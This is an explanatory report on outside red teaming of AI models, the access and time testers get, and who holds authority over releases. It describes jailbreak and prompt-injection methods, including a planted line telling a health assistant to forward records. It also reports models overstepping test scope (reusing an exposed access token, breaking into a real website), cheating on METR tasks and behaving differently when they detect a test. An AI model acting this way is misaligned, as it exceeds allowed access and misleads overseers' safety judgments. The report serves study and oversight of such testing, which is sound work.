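# Outside participation in AI red teaming and authority over model releases

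## What red teaming is, who takes part and what a decision right is

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A model's abilities come from training, not from code that engineers write line by line, so the developer tests the model afterwards to find out what it can do and where it fails.

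Red teaming is a kind of testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to get harmful outputs, dangerous abilities or plain errors out of an AI model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Testers found that "visual synonyms", requests for harmless things that look like sexual content, got past the defences against explicit images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system.

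Many testers are outsiders, meaning people or organisations that the developer does not employ. An outsider can find a serious flaw and still have no say in whether the developer releases the model.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to act as attackers against classified systems.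 After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to argue against the prevailing view.

The practice therefore had two strands, attacking a system and challenging a plan, and AI companies mostly took up the first. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) is about AI red teaming as "a Domain-Specific Evolution of Cyber Red-Teaming", according to its subtitle, and that is a fair description of what most AI red teams do. Majumdar and colleagues think part of the original practice was lost. In their account, red teaming began as part of how an organisation decides whether a project should go ahead at all, while AI companies use red teams to test something they have already built. This limits the testers' authority, because those who arrive after training can affect the terms on which a model is released but not the decision to build it.

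OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its frontier launches since DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, it began recruiting in August 2022 and took on 41 researchers and professionals in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The figures come from *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a paper by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Microsoft used its own staff. More than 20 experts probed the raw GPT-4 model, and then more than 50 tested Bing Chat, which Microsoft built on that model, in weekly rounds. Anthropic spent over 150 hours with biosecurity experts across six months of 2023.

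Governments also began using the term in 2023. A UK government paper lists model evaluations and red teaming among the practices that many leading companies committed to that July. That summer the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-team exercise. In October a US executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, and required some developers to share their results. The order is no longer in force, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) predicted that red teaming would reappear in later attempts at regulation.

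### Red teaming and its relatives

People use "red teaming" loosely. Feffer and colleagues compared six early exercises and found no agreement on scope, method or reporting. It helps to ask what each kind of test takes as input and what it produces.

| Practice | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | A fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring them | A score that allows comparison between models |
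| Red teaming | A version of the model, a brief, and testers who can change tactics as they go | Worked examples of failure, with notes on how serious they are |
| Audit | A company's claims, records, staff and systems, and a standard to hold them against | A conclusion on whether the claims are true or the company meets the standard |
| Bug bounty | An invitation to outsiders to report flaws, with a reward | Separate reports of single flaws |

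Red teaming overlaps with other activities. Ahmad and colleagues say it can take place in public contests for bounty prizes, and OpenAI turns prompts from human red teamers into automated tests that it can run again on later models. The distinction between red teaming and auditing matters more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance, and includes a company's governance and security as well as its models. A red team gives no such assurance. According to the security literature that Feffer and colleagues review, people may share less about possible weaknesses if they treat a red-team exercise as an audit.

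How much can each result prove? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a simple case. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer either at some rate *p* or at half that rate, and we want to know which. If *n* independent test prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the worse one get multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1 in 100, a clean result on all of them divides the odds by about 14, which is strong evidence. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence, while a single harmful answer would multiply them by 1.54. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether the most serious misuse risks are that rare, but if they are, a bigger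 benchmark will not settle the matter.

Skilled red teaming can do better if its attacks succeed more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur calculates that if an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, each failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If the method succeeds against 90% of both kinds, a failure provides no evidence either way. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the model does not behave better because it notices the test. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because if testers can reproduce a harmful output, the model can produce it.

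Red teaming is much better at supplying grounds for an objection than proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says that a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, especially when it had little access or money. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they have and what tools the model can use.

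### Who takes part

The developer's staff usually choose the first areas to test because they see the model first, and many of them also test it. Contractors do some of the testing. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes people at outsourcing firms who red-team other companies' systems and see the job as simulating an adversary to find technical risks. Domain experts bring knowledge the developer lacks, such as expertise in virology or a region's politics.

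Evaluation organisations test models as their main business. One is the research nonprofit METR. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's June 2026 pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments also have their own testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

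Customers take part when a developer gives them early access or when they test a model before building a product on it. Affected communities are the widest group and the hardest to invite. They include people who never use the model, such as someone whose face appears in a fake image.

The makeup of a red team affects which problems it finds. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the red team was a hand-picked group of experts, a crowd of paid online workers or conference visitors, or another language model. Some testers on a time limit kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, and left harder attacks untried. Experts generally had more time and looser limits. Taking part in these exercises does not give a tester power over the release, so an expert with months of access may have no more say in it than a conference visitor with an hour.

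### Forms of release, and which ones a developer can undo

"Release" can mean several things. A developer can keep a model for its own staff. It can give access to a limited set of partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. The developer can open the model to the public through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download.

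Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary just before the model's weights are made public. As long as the model runs on computers that the developer controls, the developer can update filters, monitor use, cut off an account or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a similar list of controls: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public. Users can then copy the model, remove its safeguards, merge it with other models and upload the result under a new name.

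Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take copies down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against determined people, who may already have the file or find it elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Even the release of a hosted model is only partly reversible. Switching off the interface stops further use, but it does not recall malicious code the model has already written.

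Internal use is the easiest form of deployment to reverse and the hardest for outsiders to see. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without reaching an outside user, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for secure infrastructure to alert outside authorities to internal deployments above regulatory thresholds. If an outsider's rights begin at public launch, they don't cover the company's internal use of the model before then.

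### Being heard and holding power

The idea that consultation is different from power has a standard source in city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, arranged what officials called participation on eight rungs, by how much power citizens had over the result:

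1. Manipulation
2. Therapy
3. Informing
4. Consultation
5. Placation
6. Partnership
7. Delegated power
8. Citizen control

She called the bottom two rungs non-participation and the next three tokenism. On the consultation rung, people answer surveys and speak at hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. On the placation rung, they sit on committees and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizen power starts at partnership, where citizens can negotiate. One of her examples is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a grant proposal that residents had not helped draft. Officials ran the meeting, told the 300 residents it was an example of "participation in planning", and asked for a show of hands on each component.

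Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single group, and she thought the real world might need 150 rungs. The ladder is also harder to apply to AI, because she wrote about poor residents dealing with city government, whereas an outside tester is often a specialist with a contract. Giving that specialist a veto would move power out of the company without giving any of it to the people who bear the harm. Her test of who can change the outcome when the other side disagrees still applies to AI.

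For releases of AI models, six positions cover most cases.

| Position | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal influence | Sway the developer through reputation, dependence or pressure | UK AISI and CAISI found safety issues, and developers fixed them before release |
| Advisory role | Give findings that the developer is free to reject | OpenAI's 41 outside experts gave feedback on GPT-4 |
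| Procedural right | Insist on testing, a hearing or reasons before release | A contract guarantees an evaluator ten days with the model |
| Veto | Stop a release that would otherwise go ahead | A safety committee may cancel a launch that is already on the calendar |
| Approval requirement | Keep a release waiting until the holder agrees | NVIDIA's framework requires a committee to approve the risk assessment for its highest-risk models |
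| Withdrawal power | Restrict or remove a model after release | A US order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline |

The examples for the procedural right and the veto are invented; the rest are real. Brundage and colleagues report the fixes that followed government testing, and the NVIDIA rule is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The committee in that rule can be NVIDIA's own ethics committee, so an approval requirement doesn't necessarily give outsiders power. The last three positions are decision rights, which are powers written into law, contract or company rules to determine, block or reverse a release. Someone with informal influence may in practice get more changed than someone with a formal right to a hearing, but that influence lasts only as long as the developer finds it worth listening.

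A veto and an approval requirement can both stop a launch, but if nobody acts, the model is released under a veto and not under an approval requirement. Suppose an evaluator gets a model ten days before launch, finds something worrying on day nine and needs ten more days to be sure. With a veto, the evaluator must either block the launch on incomplete evidence, and take the blame if the concern proves unfounded, or keep testing while the public is exposed to the possible risk. With an approval requirement, the developer loses sales and ground to rivals each extra day, so it has a reason to provide access and answer questions quickly. But a slow or overcautious approver can hold back a useful model while losing little itself.

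The default matters most when evidence is weakest. By Kaur's figures, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is almost no evidence that a model is free of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers. After such a run, a person who could veto the release would have no grounds to do so, and the model would launch. If the release instead required that person's approval, they would have no grounds to give it, and the launch would be delayed.

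The power to withdraw a model can work well when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once the weights have been released for download, withdrawal removes only the official copy and any copies that hosting sites agree to delete, so nearly all effective control has to come from powers that apply before publication.

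## How a red-team exercise is scoped and who is chosen to test

A red team mostly finds the kinds of failure it looks for, so whoever writes its brief, usually the developer, strongly influences what anyone later knows about the model. Outsiders tend to join after the developer has set the initial priorities, though they can add to them.

### The steps of a campaign

In OpenAI's November 2024 white paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues describe a campaign step by step. It starts with threat modelling, which means listing, analysing and ranking the ways a model could cause harm. The developer draws on early test results, problems with previous models and the uses it expects. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to start with a hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In cybersecurity, one answer might be the theft of passwords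 from a company's staff by a criminal who uses the model to write convincing emails.

The ranking determines the priority areas. For GPT-4, OpenAI put the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own near the top. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias in how the model depicts people. OpenAI's staff make these first choices. Testers can then refine an area or add one, and the white paper notes that red teamers should help shape its sample questions, but by then the company has already decided whom to invite. A developer that leaves medicine off its list is unlikely to recruit the doctors who might tell it to add medicine.

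The priorities determine the choice of testers. Besides expertise, OpenAI considers education, gender, age, location and languages. For GPT-4o it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the campaign for its o1 models, which covered jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, the natural sciences and AI research itself.

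Next the developer picks a version of the model. Testing an early snapshot without mitigations shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing a late snapshot shows whether the mitigations work.

The choice of interface affects how people test and who can take part. An API lets testers send prompts in bulk from a script. A chat window shows them what a customer would see and encourages them to explore. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that show several answers side by side, with set questions about them. These interfaces require different levels of technical skill, so a developer that offers only an API in effect excludes most nurses and schoolteachers.

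The instructions tell testers what the model can do, what safeguards it has, which areas have priority and how to record what they find. A report typically contains the prompt and response, a category, a severity rating and a note explaining the rating. OpenAI uses a fixed format partly so that it can turn good prompts into automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues expect that the format will have to change as conversations get longer and models use more tools. A form with one box for the prompt and one for the response is poorly suited to recording a harm that builds up over forty messages.

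### Open-ended and structured instructions

Testers given open-ended instructions can try whatever they like with the model. OpenAI uses this approach when it wants to learn about new risks. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in the defences against misleading images, self-harm imagery and sexual content. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Testers given only a list of forbidden topics would probably have missed this, because the words of the reply could be harmless.

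Structured instructions name the domains and threat models to test, and sometimes the exact requests to make. The developer can then compare results from one version of the model to the next and see which areas nobody has tested. But a structured test provides little information about anything the instructions leave out.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 in which OpenAI supplied a set of malicious requests about cyberattacks and an outside tester, UK AISI, chose the method. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the requests, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that carried the pattern from one turn of the conversation to the next. This is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but much weaker evidence about kinds of harm that were not on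 OpenAI's list.

The playbook recommends that evaluators state which claim they are testing, because different claims need different set-ups. They may want to know the most a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another model. The result of the first kind of test can depend on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) the brief allows. When UK AISI raised the allowance in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so even a careful team would have underestimated the model with the smaller allowance.

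The two kinds of instruction work well in sequence. After the open-ended testing of DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and built automated tests from them. The risk is that a developer may rerun the old prompts on its next model and skip the open-ended testing.

### Practice in 2026

AI models now do much of the attacking at OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fixed sets of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote, as well as attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks. People inside and outside the company also test for jailbreaks. The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model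 reads) from its online contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September 2026, OpenAI also named four areas that it wants the outside organisations assessing its models to test and seven principles for them to follow. It asked for time to fix problems they found before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

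Anthropic published recommendations on safety evaluation in November 2026. According to Business Standard, it advises developers to involve psychologists, biologists, political scientists or other subject experts, depending on the risk, and to let them help decide what counts as harmful behaviour. If those experts came from outside the company, outsiders would be involved much earlier than in OpenAI's white paper. Anthropic also recommends simulated conversations in which a second model plays the user, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. These recommendations are advice to the field, so they are weaker evidence of how Anthropic runs its own campaigns. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams. Business Standard reports that much of the testing at all these companies remains in-house.

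In its July 2026 post *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft argues that many of the most serious failures involve languages, regions or specialist fields that no internal team can cover alone.

In the summer of 2026, the scope of two tests became a safety problem, as OpenAI (2026) described. In one, UK AISI asked models to break into a simulated network and left internet access on so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. UK AISI specified which networks the models could attack and which systems were off limits, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's model had left exposed.

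In the other case, the testing firm Irregular meant its environment to be offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation and stopping conditions with its partners. When a model can act, the brief has to set out the limits of the test for the model as well as the tester.

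### Routes by which outsiders join

| Route | Who pays | Who picks the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standing expert network | The developer, project by project | The developer at first; members can widen the list |
| Specialist firm | Usually the developer, as the firm's client | The client sets the target and the firm designs the attacks |
| Evaluation organisation | The developer offers money or free use of the model; some organisations decline | The organisation, within a risk area it agrees with the developer |
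| Online arena | The organiser or a sponsor, often through prizes | The organiser sets the goals and players choose their tactics |
| Microsoft's alliance: university gifts | Microsoft | The university labs |
| Microsoft's alliance: specialist network | Microsoft's announcement gives no terms | Microsoft, which looks for expertise it lacks |

OpenAI opened a standing red-teaming network to applicants in 2023. It asked for expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but did not require experience with AI. Members sign confidentiality agreements and may work as few as five hours a year. OpenAI chooses which members to call for each project, so membership does not guarantee a part in testing a particular model. A separate OpenAI scheme, *Early access for safety testing*, invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early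 access gives testers with research or business interests of their own a head start on everyone else.

Evaluation organisations have more freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods to a capability such as hacking or deception. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, and payment does not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an organisation may still want to be invited back. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports questions about the independence of the whole field.

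In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators who will work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is the task most directly related to scope.

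Online arenas bring in far more people and attacks than any panel of experts. One organiser interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had run a competition with more than 2 million chats, far too many to hire people to read. The players received set scenarios and constraints, so an arena works well for finding new routes to a known harm but poorly for finding harms the organiser has not thought of.

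Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance has two distinct parts. One consists of unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The labs choose their own questions, with some studying how attackers can manipulate AI systems and others how AI can help defenders. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, puts the gift to Tseng's lab at the University of Washington at $25,000. If every lab received that amount, the total would be $450,000, a very small sum for Microsoft. At least one of the 18 recipients already had ties to the company, since Tseng had been a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research and contributed to Microsoft's safety work there.

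The gifts support research, and in its announcement Microsoft does not promise the labs a place in any particular campaign. The labs are free to choose their questions but may be far from any launch. The alliance also includes a network of specialists who can join red teaming directly, in fields, languages and cultures that Microsoft's staff do not cover well. These specialists are close to the testing, but Microsoft identifies the gaps they work on. Of all these outside groups, evaluation organisations come closest to having both the freedom to choose their questions and a place near the testing.

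### Two interview studies

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied people who build or reuse red-team datasets, the collections of hostile prompts that many later tests rely on. They searched public repositories, found 107 suitable people, invited 76 and interviewed 22 for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused them. All had a background in computing, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry.

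Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for the ones that work. Nineteen tested only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. None had worked with experts from outside computing on red teaming, although one said that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. The interviewees rarely asked who a risk would affect, and tended to assume a general user rather than, for example, a teenager or an elderly person.

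People who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because these seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another built a dataset on social stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Such choices are hard to avoid, but later users of the dataset inherit them, often without noticing.

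The finding about single exchanges probably no longer applies to the largest developers. One interviewee said the field was about a year and a half old, and OpenAI's 2026 tests include long, adaptive conversations. The finding about missing expertise fits academic dataset builders better than companies that recruit chemists and doctors for their campaigns. It still matters for those companies if they use public datasets for routine tests.

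*Organization Matters*, a 2025 study of workplaces, reports interviews with 17 people in China, recruited through social media and then through the contacts of earlier interviewees. The group included red teamers at technology companies and outsourcing firms, engineers who did red teaming on the side, university researchers and a product manager. More than half had less than a year's experience.

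Eleven people described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described cases where it began just before release. At that stage a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester recalled a boss who hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team got far enough into a weather forecasting system to pause the sensors. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster stories and considered using them for promotion. When the team showed that the flaw lay in the system's architecture, furious managers ordered the team to stop.

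Some briefs in the study were very narrow. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company described a team that discussed only the keywords each member had to watch. Interviewees gave vague and varied answers when asked whom they were trying to protect, and few used any research on actual users. One company recruited outside users, but it chose aggressive ones and assigned them to cause disruption.

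These accounts come from seventeen people, found partly through one another, so they can't show how common these experiences are. Several of the seventeen worked on shopping, teaching or therapy apps rather than frontier models. Their accounts do show how a campaign can fail even with capable testers, such as when a company gives them a list of keywords or brings them in when the only result it wants is a pass.

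### One model, two scopes

Suppose a developer wants to offer its model as an assistant in a health app. Users can ask about symptoms and upload test results, and the assistant can message their clinic. The developer asks its security team to scope a campaign, then asks a patients' organisation to scope another for the same version of the model. The two campaigns in this invented example broadly match the white paper's sample questions for cybersecurity and healthcare.

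| Decision | Security team | Patients' organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of what? | Stolen records, messages that the user never approved | False reassurance, wrong doses, invented medical references |
| To whom? | Account holders and the clinic | People with long-term illnesses, carers, people who read the app in a second language |
| Posed by whom or what? | A deliberate attacker | The model's own mistakes in ordinary use |
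| Testers | Penetration testers and automated attackers | Patients, carers and a pharmacist |
| Interface | API, with thousands of scripted attempts | The app itself, on a phone, over several days |
| A serious finding | Data leaves the account | A reasonable person would delay treatment or take the wrong drug |

The security team uploads a laboratory report with a line of hidden text that tells the assistant to forward the user's records to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, the team has a clear, repeatable finding. The patients' organisation has a man mention in his first message that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and ask six messages later whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so it is also a clear finding if the assistant approves the ibuprofen without accounting for the warfarin.

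The security team would miss the warfarin case because nobody attacked anything, no data leaked, and the answer was polite and broke no content rule. It would also miss an assistant so cautious that it sends every worried parent to the emergency department, or one whose answers are correct but too long for a frightened person to read. *Organization Matters* describes a similar problem with a real therapy app. Psychologists had advised on the app, but users grew impatient with the standard questionnaires when an AI gave them, and the company had to shorten them. Doctors on the security team's panel might not have predicted that impatience either.

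The patients' organisation would miss the hidden text, because its members upload real reports and have no reason to tamper with them. It would probably miss a flaw that shows one user's results to another once in 50,000 sessions, because a few dozen volunteers cannot look for something that rare the way a script can. Its members might also never ask what the clinic's staff see when the assistant sends a message in a patient's name.

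Some failures would get past both the security team and the patients. For example, an attacker could plant false dosage advice on a web page that the assistant consults. No data would leave the account, but the user would get a confident, wrong answer. The security team could plant such a page but has defined success as theft, while the patients would recognise the bad advice but would never plant it. To find this failure, the developer would need to put people from both groups in the same campaign before either group had finished writing its list.

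## Access, time and contract terms for outside testers

Even a well-written brief is of little use to a tester who has the model for only three days and can use it only through a chat window. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a tester needs into access to the model, information about it and time. The paper is an attempt to specify what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't define.

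Giving testers more information, access or time only partly makes up for a lack of the others. A tester who knows everything about the training data will still struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) by sending prompts. One with access to the model's internals may not be able to inspect them in a week.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. The developer can give testers more than the public product offers. It might provide snapshots from different stages of training, switch off the filters, or show the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It might also provide a "helpful-only" version, not trained to refuse harmful requests.

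Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The tester may see log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each possible next token, or some of the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally). The tester may also fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access lets the tester see all the activations, as well as the gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would change its output. It also lets them choose the goal of the fine-tuning and examine the safety filters separately.

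| Access | What it helps a tester find | Security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Jailbreaks and dangerous abilities that prompts can bring out | Someone could misuse a version without safeguards |
| Grey-box | Rare outputs, abilities that fine-tuning brings back, weak points in filters | Log-probabilities can reveal the model's size and design; leaked bypass methods could help attackers |
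| White-box | Hidden abilities and behaviours that prompts miss | A tester might reconstruct parts of the model, or in extreme cases its weights |

Suppose a harmful reply always starts with a certain token, which the model produces once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need thousands of samples to see it once, but a tester with access to log-probabilities could read that probability from a single response.

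The case for white-box access has become stronger because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance and found moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of samples. The model still answered correctly, but it's hard to know how much to infer from good behaviour when a model shows signs of detecting the test.

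Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed the reasoning in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning as it worked, which standard black-box access does not allow.

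Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show they don't need it. Apollo tests models for a living, so it stands to benefit from such access, but the o3 result is good evidence that a black-box test can make a model look safer than it is. Draft EU rules apply a similar idea to official evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the rules would cover the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

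### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of non-public information: what went into the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, what its own tests found, and what mitigations it uses. Developers can disclose each in anything from a bare statement to full records. On internal tests, for example, a developer might only confirm that its results do not contradict the tester's, as OpenAI did for METR in an earlier evaluation. A developer might instead describe its methods and sample sizes, or share complete reports and transcripts.

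METR (2026) needed such information in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly from benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

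### Time

The EU code describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most of the serious risks and test methods it covers. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times published up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list leaves out the many tests with no published duration.

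| Model and release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

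METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, the longest documented window among these models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that one developer's longest continuous testing window was between two and three weeks. Anthropic said the testing of Sonnet 4.5 was on "fairly short notice". UK AISI got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

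In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to a new model or repeat failed runs. Apollo received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one.

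A longer testing window makes it more likely that the model snapshot outside testers examine will be out of date by launch. To reduce this problem, they can test an early snapshot in depth and then repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels, which they believe match three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They based this interpretation on what companies had made public.

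| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with snapshots, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, how the filters work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and filter responses | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
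| AL3 | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards the tester's own goal, and the filters themselves | AL2 plus full internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

AL1 gives basic assurance, and the paper suggests it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 suits a significant jump in ability, because testers can fine-tune the model to see what a determined user could make it do, and can attack the filters more precisely. The paper suggests AL3 for a step change in ability when the release decision depends on the result.

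None of the tests in the table of testing times clearly meets even AL1's minimum of 20 business days. Nearly all were far shorter, and METR's work on GPT-5 took three weeks. A developer may therefore provide the helpful-only model and full chain of thought that AL1 requires, yet still fall short of AL1 because the testing period is too brief. Apollo's proposed minimum is more demanding than AL2 in one respect, because it includes activations, which are not on AL2's list.

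As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which will analyse models during training, may change that. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 already within the companies' reach, since OpenAI had previously given outsiders fine-tuning access and log-probabilities.

### What a clean test can show

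Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester tries *n* requests drawn at random from the kind that users will send. The chance that every one passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

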